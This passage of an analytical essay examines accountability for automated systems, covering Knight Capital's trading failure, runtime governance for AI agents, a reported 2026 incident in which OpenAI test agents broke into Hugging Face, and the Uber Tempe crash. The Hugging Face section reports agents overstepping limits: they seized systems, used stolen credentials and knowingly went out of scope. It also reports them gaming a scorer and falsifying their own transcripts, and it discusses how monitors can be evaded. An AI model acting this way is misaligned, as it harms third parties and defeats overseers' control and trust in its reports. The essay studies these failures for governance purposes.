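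The SEC calculated that a faulty program placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. Someone who noticed the fault that quickly would still be too late to prevent them, so the checks have to run before an order reaches the market.

Under the rule, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls that are "reasonably designed" to reject:

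- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is out of range or they seem to duplicate earlier ones
- orders that would break other trading rules, or that come from people without authorisation.

The broker must manage these controls itself, with narrow exceptions. It must also describe them in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply and that the review took place. Periodic testing of the controls is the basis for this certification, according to the *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

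People still make judgements under this system, but about the limits instead of each order. This is close to the weaker version of Phan's argument, with the chief executive accountable for the checks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading volume in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after brokers first had to comply with the rule, a software fault cost Knight more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

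Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. But a technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

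When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending small orders after the customers' orders were complete. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and unintended short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks.

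Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that large positions were building up. The screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. While doing so, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

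These people were on the loop, and some were watching closely, but they lacked the information and time that Artzt and deVadoss's definition of meaningful oversight requires. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

### What the rule required and what Knight lacked

| | The rule required | Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| Capital limit | Automatic rejection of orders that would exceed a limit for the whole firm | A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, with no link to an automatic firm-wide limit |
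| Mistaken orders | Rejection of orders that look wrong or duplicate others | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate check on what left it |
| Written description | A record of the controls | An incomplete record, which left out one trading desk until July 2012 |
| Regular review | An assessment of whether the controls worked | Reviews that did not consider a fault in the router |
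| Certification | The chief executive's statement that the controls complied | A statement that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The rule does not mention a second technician or a procedure for disconnecting a router, but the SEC treated their absence as a breach of the broker's general duty to manage its risks. A general duty lets a regulator penalise failures that nobody thought to list, but a firm may learn what the duty covers only after it has failed.

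A second check of the installation would have caught this particular error. The missing firm-wide capital limit was probably the most important gap, though, because such a limit could have stopped the router whatever the cause, even if nobody understood the fault.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Its managers had plenty to lose, yet they corrected a known error without becoming more careful in general. Phan criticizes retrained AI models for the same failing.

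### Who answered for the loss

Knight was the only respondent in the SEC's case. It paid a $12 million penalty to the US Treasury and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and the way it developed software. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also bore the trading loss, which was about 38 times the penalty. Its trades had moved share prices, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. The settlement did not compensate those who lost.

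The SEC did not charge the technician or the chief executive in this case. The chief executive had signed the certification in March 2012, after eight senior employees signed supporting statements. The SEC found that the word "processes" was an unintentional drafting error, which the chief executive did not notice, and that all the signatories believed Knight was complying. It counted the defective certificate as a violation by the company.

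A certification gives the regulator a named person to question and gives senior managers a reason to ask for a review. At Knight, however, it was close to a clerk's hurried approval of an invoice, although the chief executive had far more time to read one document a year than a clerk has for each invoice. One case can't show how well certification works in general, especially since brokers whose managers took it seriously and fixed their controls in time would not appear in an enforcement case.

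### European rules and the power to cancel everything

European rules focus more on who approves a trading program and each change to it. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), someone chosen by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm uses or substantially updates it. The firm must record who made each material change to the software, who approved it and when. It must also set limits in advance on the size and number of orders, the positions the algorithm can build up and the number of markets it can use. Every year, the firm must produce a validation report for senior management to approve and test its systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for meeting these requirements.

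The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. *Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's securities regulator ESMA, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order or any subset of them, though the firm does not need one button for all its systems.

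Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made, and its router would have kept sending new orders until someone switched it off. The European regulation separately requires firms to be able to switch off an algorithm where necessary. It also requires compliance staff to be in contact at all times with someone who can use the kill functionality. That might have helped at Knight, where technicians were repairing the system when someone should have disconnected it.

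### Rules that take account of an agent's earlier steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a similar system of automatic checks for AI agents. They argue that the harm often lies in a sequence of actions, each of which looks innocent. An agent may have good reason to read a customer database and to send emails, but if it reads the database and then sends an email, it may be leaking data. Ordinary permissions can't detect this, because the agent is allowed to do both. A prompt that forbids it makes a leak less likely but can't prevent one. *SARC* (2026), a similar framework, starts from the same criticism of prompts and fixed permissions.

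Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner, P is the path of steps it has taken, and s* is the action it proposes next. Σ is the shared state of the organisation, such as which data its other agents have opened. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The policy engine, a program outside the agent, combines the results of all the rules, then allows the action, blocks it, or pauses it to give the agent a hint or ask a person. The same inputs always produce the same result, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision. A second AI model that approves actions, like the one in Claude Code, can't guarantee this.

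Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager wants to approve any payment that would bring a supplier's account above €50,000 in a day. In the morning the payment agent sends €30,000 to an account, and in the afternoon it proposes to send €25,000 more. A €50,000 limit on single payments would allow both. The path-based rule adds them up, gets €55,000 and returns 1, so the engine pauses the second payment and asks the finance manager. If she approves, her approval becomes a step in the path, and the rule returns 0 for that payment.

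If a different agent had made the morning payment, the afternoon agent's path would not include it. The rule would have to use Σ, where the engine can record every agent's payments. Knight needed the same kind of total for the whole firm.

The forged invoice for €40,000 would still get through, because it is below the limit. To catch it, the finance manager would need another rule that returns 1 if the account number has changed and the path contains no confirmation from the supplier.

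Some rules return values between 0 and 1. The engine combines them by multiplying the probabilities that each rule is not broken and subtracting the result from 1. If ten rules each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The engine might then block an action even though every individual score is low, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that the rules are independent, so it overstates the risk when the same fact raises several scores.

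The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine of this kind. In Kyvvu's product the scores are only ratings of severity, because nobody has enough labelled records of agents' behaviour to turn them into reliable probabilities. But Kaptein and colleagues want an organisation to set a budget for expected violations, much as a broker sets a capital limit. A broker can count its capital, whereas an organisation would calculate its expected violations from the rules' scores. If those scores are too low, the organisation will appear to be within its budget when it is not.

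An agent that can write and run code might also bypass the engine, much as naked access bypassed a broker's checks. Kaptein and colleagues recommend limiting or isolating that ability in high-risk uses, and blocking all actions by default if the engine fails.

### How far the comparison with trading holds

Trading suits automatic limits unusually well. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) gives a test for which rules software can enforce while an agent is running. The system must be able to observe the action before or as it happens, decide clearly whether it breaks the rule, and intervene early enough to reduce the risk. If a rule fails this test but the actions it covers leave enough evidence, an organisation can audit compliance afterwards. A capital limit passes the test easily, because a program can calculate whether an order would exceed the limit before sending it.

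Software can also enforce rules for some of an AI agent's work. Koch and Wellbrock conclude that it can hold a purchasing agent to a list of approved suppliers and a spending threshold. It can't determine whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Even a clear rule can fail if it relies on old data. If the list is outdated, the agent may send a purchase order to a supplier that is no longer approved.

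Losses also become visible much faster in trading. Knight's staff could see positions building up within minutes, even if they did not understand them. The wholesaler learned about the forged invoice a month later, and rejected job applicants may never learn that an agent's ranking was biased. A company that does not learn of losses promptly has little basis for setting a limit or noticing that the limit is wrong.

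However, a capital limit restricts how much damage a bad decision or a fault can do, without anyone having to judge whether a trade is wise. Companies can limit many AI agents in the same way, by capping how many records an agent deletes in an hour, how many emails it sends or how much it spends. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends budgets and stopping conditions of this sort, and limiting an agent's physical interventions to reversible ones. Such caps would help most against an agent that repeats a mistake thousands of times, as Knight's router did.

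They help much less when a single action does all the harm, such as renewing a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are failing. An organisation then needs a better check on that action, or a person who reviews it while it can still be undone. *SARC* includes a human review queue that accounts for how long each action remains reversible.

Knight also had a strong financial reason to limit its trading, because the losses were its own, but still failed to. A company whose agent harms patients or strangers may lose little unless the law makes it pay. Knight's $12 million penalty was small compared with its trading loss, but a penalty might be most of what such a company loses.

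## The attack on Hugging Face and what agents' records can show

Even a company that limits its agents well will sometimes have to work out afterwards what they did. Auditable pipelines, the first of the three possible replacements for human orchestration, depend on the company being able to do this. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had approved their actions, but OpenAI had recorded most of what they did and much of their reasoning.

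Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI, and the other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who examined the agents' behaviour while working on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

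### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to break into a target program. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version.

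| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes in a shared internal service during training, and reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
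| 8–10 July | Started a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the new activity until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |

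The agents gained administrator access to several clusters of machines within 13 hours of first running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine.

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack came two weeks before it. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced this to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, staff repaired the service after the agents took it over. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not recognise how significant the agents' communication was. People were on the loop both times and had much of the information they needed.

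### How OpenAI identified its own agents

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

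OpenAI discovered its agents' role while investigating unusual activity inside its own systems, which its security tool had flagged on 19 July. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

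The two companies had to combine their records to connect the agents to the attack. Hugging Face could see the actions but not who was responsible for them, while OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' work but had not linked them to the attack. An audit trail that only the deployer can read is of little use to a victim who does not know who the deployer is. Giving each agent its own identity, as Microsoft does for its invoice agent, would help only if the agent used it, and these agents used other people's credentials.

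### What the agents did and why

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 agents took part in the attack. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they chose 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. For 93 of the messages, they found the exact action that produced each one, and they linked six others to an agent in the transcripts.

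The investigators could also trace who had given work to whom. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in.

The agents even had a form of approval process. One asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first accepted the veto. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, received none and went ahead. A reviewer at a company might have recorded that both decisions went through proper approval, although no person had taken part and the agents were in the middle of a break-in.

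The agents' motive was harder to establish. Many had tasks they could not complete as intended. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same account in July. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to derive the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check OpenAI had not set up.

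This conclusion is based on 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. The difference still matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to disguise how they got them.

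The written reasoning also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, which would have been hard to establish from their actions alone. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

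### What stayed uncertain

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, such as a record of one command when the agent had run another. The agents were developing ways to deceive the scorer. The false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained control of the system that held it, so they could have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think deletion is unlikely but could not rule it out.

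The investigators also could not explain why many agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The agents probably had not run out of budget, and the investigators suspect that some outside process ended their runs. The attack therefore slowed more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

No person could read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was misleading. One reviewing agent described an attacking agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. A second suggested that the first had overstated the concern,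 partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no specific lie by GPT-5.6 Sol but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over almost three weeks and used about $400,000 of computing credits. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the activity connected with the attack. One of the investigators' most important findings, that agents had successfully falsified records, came only on the third visit, when OpenAI provided a nearly complete set of transcripts.

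### What a monitor cannot learn from text

Better analysts would not remove all of this uncertainty. Mason's formal result, which Phan cites against using machines to check machines, applies to any monitor that sees only a model's text. Suppose two agents report in exactly the same words that they tested a backup, but one of them invented the result. A monitor that sees only those words must judge both reports the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

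The argument assumes that the monitor has no other source of information and that an invented report can look the same as an honest one. A fabrication can still be caught when either assumption is false. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could compare transcripts with the message board, and OpenAI could compare its files with Hugging Face's records. The false entries they found were also crude.

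Access to a model's internal state could give a monitor more evidence. As a model writes, it computes numbers that do not appear in the text, such as the probability of each possible next word. If those numbers differ between honest and invented reports, a monitor could use them to tell apart reports that look identical. Researchers would have to show that the difference is reliable and that models do not learn to hide it. Outside monitors would also need the developer's permission to see the numbers. Wijk and colleagues could not even question the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Internal state would also be poor evidence of whether a command had reached another company's server. That server's log could show this more directly.

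Written reasoning gives investigators more text, and in this case it was often candid. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. Future agents may not be so open. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Reconstruction and prevention

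A reconstruction can explain an attack and help prevent the next one, but it comes too late to stop the attack itself. People also could not have stopped this attack by reading every message. The agents sent about 63,000 messages, not counting files, in roughly five days, an average of more than eight a minute around the clock. Many were in a compressed shorthand that even the investigators struggled to understand. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the US Senate that detailed human supervision is often impossible at this speed and volume.

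But the staff on call on 27 June already knew that agents in a hacking test were misusing an internal service, so they did not need to read every message. A rule that such a test must stop until someone understands what is happening would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face. One person can apply that rule to thousands of agents because she doesn't have to judge each action.

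OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. Automated monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, much as Singapore advises denying an action when the supervisor is unreachable.

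OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but Wijk and colleagues did not check this. Even if the claim is correct, the alert would have prevented the attack only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received the June alert let the test continue. Pausing by default is therefore probably a more important change than earlier detection. Limits enforced before an action, like those on a broker's orders, would provide protection even if nobody responded.

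### Who answers for the attack

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents in June, or kept the tests switched off in July until they understood how the agents were communicating. Hugging Face could only detect the intrusion and shut the agents out, which it did after they had copied private data.

OpenAI has to explain the attack to Hugging Face, to its own board and to the public. It has given a detailed account of what the agents did, but has explained much less about why staff let the test continue on 27 June. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The decision to continue was the most important one, and an audit trail of the agents does not explain it because staff made that decision.

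Hugging Face bore the immediate cost of the intrusion. The lawsuits and legislative bills that followed address who should ultimately pay for such harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. In a negligence case, a lack of malice would not show that OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

OpenAI changed its own conduct by shutting down the research model, restricting network access and expanding its monitoring. Fear of being shut down would not have restrained all the agents. Some volunteered for experiments they expected to end their runs or ruin their scores, because the results might help other agents. This fits Phan's doubt that deterrence works on current AI systems, although it also shows that agents can accept a loss to help a group.

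### What would make an audit independent

An auditor's independence depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can overrule the findings. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood investigate, and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. It paid them no fee but supplied the computing credits. It could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say they noted in the report any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

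They also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and the report includes plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But auditors who rely on companies' goodwill for access to future incidents have a reason to be gentle in their reports.

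The limits on scope probably mattered more than the deletions. Wijk and colleagues did not assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how well the company had investigated the incident. METR had earlier called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that such a full investigation could take weeks or months. The narrower investigation gave the public useful facts sooner, but it left OpenAI to judge its own response.

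Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, would make auditing depend less on a developer's willingness to be audited. The auditors would be less independent if developers could still choose and pay them, as companies commonly do for financial audits. An annual audit could also miss a five-day incident unless the auditor examines how the company handled its alerts throughout the year.

California's registry of auditors covers who is eligible to do audits. If the state can remove careless auditors from the registry, they have a reason to be careful, much as doctors do because they can lose their licences. But a registry alone does not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it, or from dropping an auditor after a critical report.

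Outside evaluators embedded in a company could notice a bad decision while the company could still change it. One at OpenAI might have questioned the decision on 27 June, but would have needed the authority to stop the test. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company also chooses whom to admit and can end their access. The White House accord is voluntary too, so the company makes the final decision if it disagrees with an auditor.

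In a stronger arrangement, a public body would appoint the auditor and pay it from a charge on all developers. The developer could ask to keep trade secrets out of the published report, but someone else would decide. The auditor would also need the power to demand complete records, including those of what staff knew and decided, and to keep copies where neither the developer nor its agents could alter them.

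## Self-driving vehicles and the shift of liability from driver to company

Audits can establish what an unsupervised system did, but someone still has to be held responsible for it. The second possible replacement for human orchestration makes a company or an insurer liable, whether or not anyone there was watching the system. The United Kingdom has passed legislation that does this for self-driving vehicles. Arizona had no such law in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and prosecutors charged the employee who was supposed to be watching the road.

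### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

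The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and to rely on the safety driver if the danger was real. After that second, it was too late to avoid the crash, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's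 simulations, its system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was therefore the last safeguard. Uber expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, watch the road and the software, and log unusual events on a tablet. Two people had shared this work until autumn 2017, when Uber cut the crew to one so it could run more cars. Phone records show that her personal phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip, and the cabin camera shows that she spent nearly a third of it looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact.

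The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. An attentive driver could have seen Herzberg as the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car. That is enough time for an ordinary driver, but a safety driver also has to decide in those two seconds whether the software is about to brake by itself.

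The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber recorded video in the cabin but rarely reviewed it, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at the video of her before the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

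### One person prosecuted

In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*). The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", while her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone and that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber put her in the car alone.

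Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Meyer, 2019), but no criminal court examined its decisions about braking, staffing and supervision. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages, so the family could not have relied on the report's findings about Uber at trial.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to illustrate a wider pattern, in which the person nearest a failure absorbs the blame despite having had limited power to prevent it. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. Green's criticism of oversight mandates describes a similar shift of blame.

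Elish shows how official rules can produce this result. US aviation standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the failure counts as the pilot's, not the autopilot's. Bainbridge warned about this kind of sudden takeover.

The pattern isn't universal. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that months of inquiry had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the accidents became public, and that the technician could not have known the machine was malfunctioning. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking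 down.

Elish wrote before the guilty plea, and her concept fits Vasquez only in part. Vasquez broke a rule she knew and could probably have saved Herzberg's life by watching the road, so holding her responsible seems fair. The stronger complaint is that Uber relied on one bored person to compensate for brakes it had disabled, made little effort to check that she was watching, and faced no charge.

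### The company behind the car

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To pass the self-driving test, it must be able to do this safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. A car might pass for motorways in dry weather but not for city centres. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

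If a car passes, the transport secretary can authorise it, and a company becomes its *authorised self-driving entity*. That company is generally responsible for keeping the car up to the standard, and must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do so. A public register lists the company responsible for each authorisation. For journeys with nobody in control, the Act also allows for a licensed operator, who must detect and respond to problems.

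A person who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself is the *user-in-charge*. Under Part 2 of the Act, she commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. She remains responsible for other things, such as being qualified to drive.

The car may issue a *transition demand*, a request for her to take over. The company must design it so that she can notice it and has enough time to prepare while the car keeps driving safely. Another alert marks the end of that time. If she still hasn't taken control, the car must respond safely.

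She loses her immunity when the period ends, but keeps it if the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely with her not responding. This avoids the problem Elish found in autopilot certification, because offering the person a chance to take over does not excuse the machine from everything that follows. She also has no immunity if:

- the offence concerns where the car is parked and she has chosen to leave it there
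- the car enters a road without paying a toll or charge
- she has deliberately tampered with the car, or knows that someone else has, so that it drives itself outside its approved places or circumstances.

One weakness is that a user-in-charge who claims immunity must generally prove that the system was driving and that no transition period had run out. The best evidence would be the car's data, which the company may hold. The Act lets the government make companies share data, and mentions public authorities, manufacturers and insurers as possible recipients, but not the user-in-charge.

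The company faces sanctions of its own. The transport secretary can demand information from it and suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car commits a traffic offence or no longer meets the standard. The secretary can also suspend the authorisation temporarily while investigating a suspected breach. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes fines, orders to provide redress, and possible criminal liability where false safety information leads to a death or serious injury.

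### The insurer pays first

The earlier *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with compensation. Its first part makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless, and the person in the driving seat can claim for their own injuries. The legal scholar Goudkamp describes this as strict liability followed by secondary claims.

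Those secondary claims let the insurer recover what it paid from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer must prove that liability under existing negligence and product liability law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains, and under the 2018 Act it cannot recover more than that party would have owed the victim. If it fails, it bears the loss. After the victim has been paid, there is still a difficult dispute over whose code or sensor failed, but it is between companies with lawyers and engineers. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was partly to blame.

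### What is in force

Only some of this applies today. The insurance rules for vehicles the government lists as self-driving have been in force since April 2021. The part of the 2024 Act that allows permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). This part supports the small trials of taxi and bus services without a safety driver that the Department for Transport announced in 2025.

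The user-in-charge's immunity and the duties of authorised companies are not yet in force, so no court has tested Britain's detailed answer to the liability problem raised by Tempe. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026), the full Act is expected to start taking effect in late 2027.

### The Tempe crash under British law

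The 2024 Act would not have protected Vasquez. Her job was to monitor the road and intervene immediately if needed, so her car was not travelling autonomously under the Act's definition, and she would have been liable like any other driver.

Suppose the British Act is fully in force and the government has authorised a car with the same flaws as Uber's. Its owner is in the driving seat with the system on. The car fails to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, issues no transition demand and kills her.

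| | Arizona, 2018 | Britain, with the 2024 Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have stopped it | Vasquez, in the last few seconds; Uber, by keeping Volvo's braking on or a second operator in the car | The company, through better design and testing; the government, by refusing to authorise the car for that road |
| Who must explain it | Vasquez, to a criminal court; Uber, to the NTSB, which makes recommendations and does not assign fault | The company, which must answer the government's demands for information |
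| Who pays | Uber, through a settlement with the family | The car's insurer, which can then claim against the company |
| Whose conduct changes | Uber's, after the crash | The company's, if it wants to keep its authorisation; perhaps also the insurer's, through its prices |

The owner might have stopped the car if she had looked up, but she had no duty to watch for pedestrians and committed no offence when the car failed to brake. She was still legally the driver for other purposes, so she could conceivably have broken a separate rule, such as one on phone use. The Act lets the government clarify how such rules apply to someone in her position.

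The largest difference is the regulator's role. When Uber tested in Arizona, the state did not evaluate its plans before the cars went on the road. A British regulator would have to assess whether the car could safely drive itself on that particular road. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the hazard was foreseeable and a competent assessment should have covered it. But the arrangement depends on the regulator finding such flaws, and any it misses may again come to light only after someone dies.

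When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car, added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation of the crash, its updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. These changes could save many more people than Vasquez's conviction, and they show how much Uber could have done before the crash.

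### When the company calls the driver a supervisor

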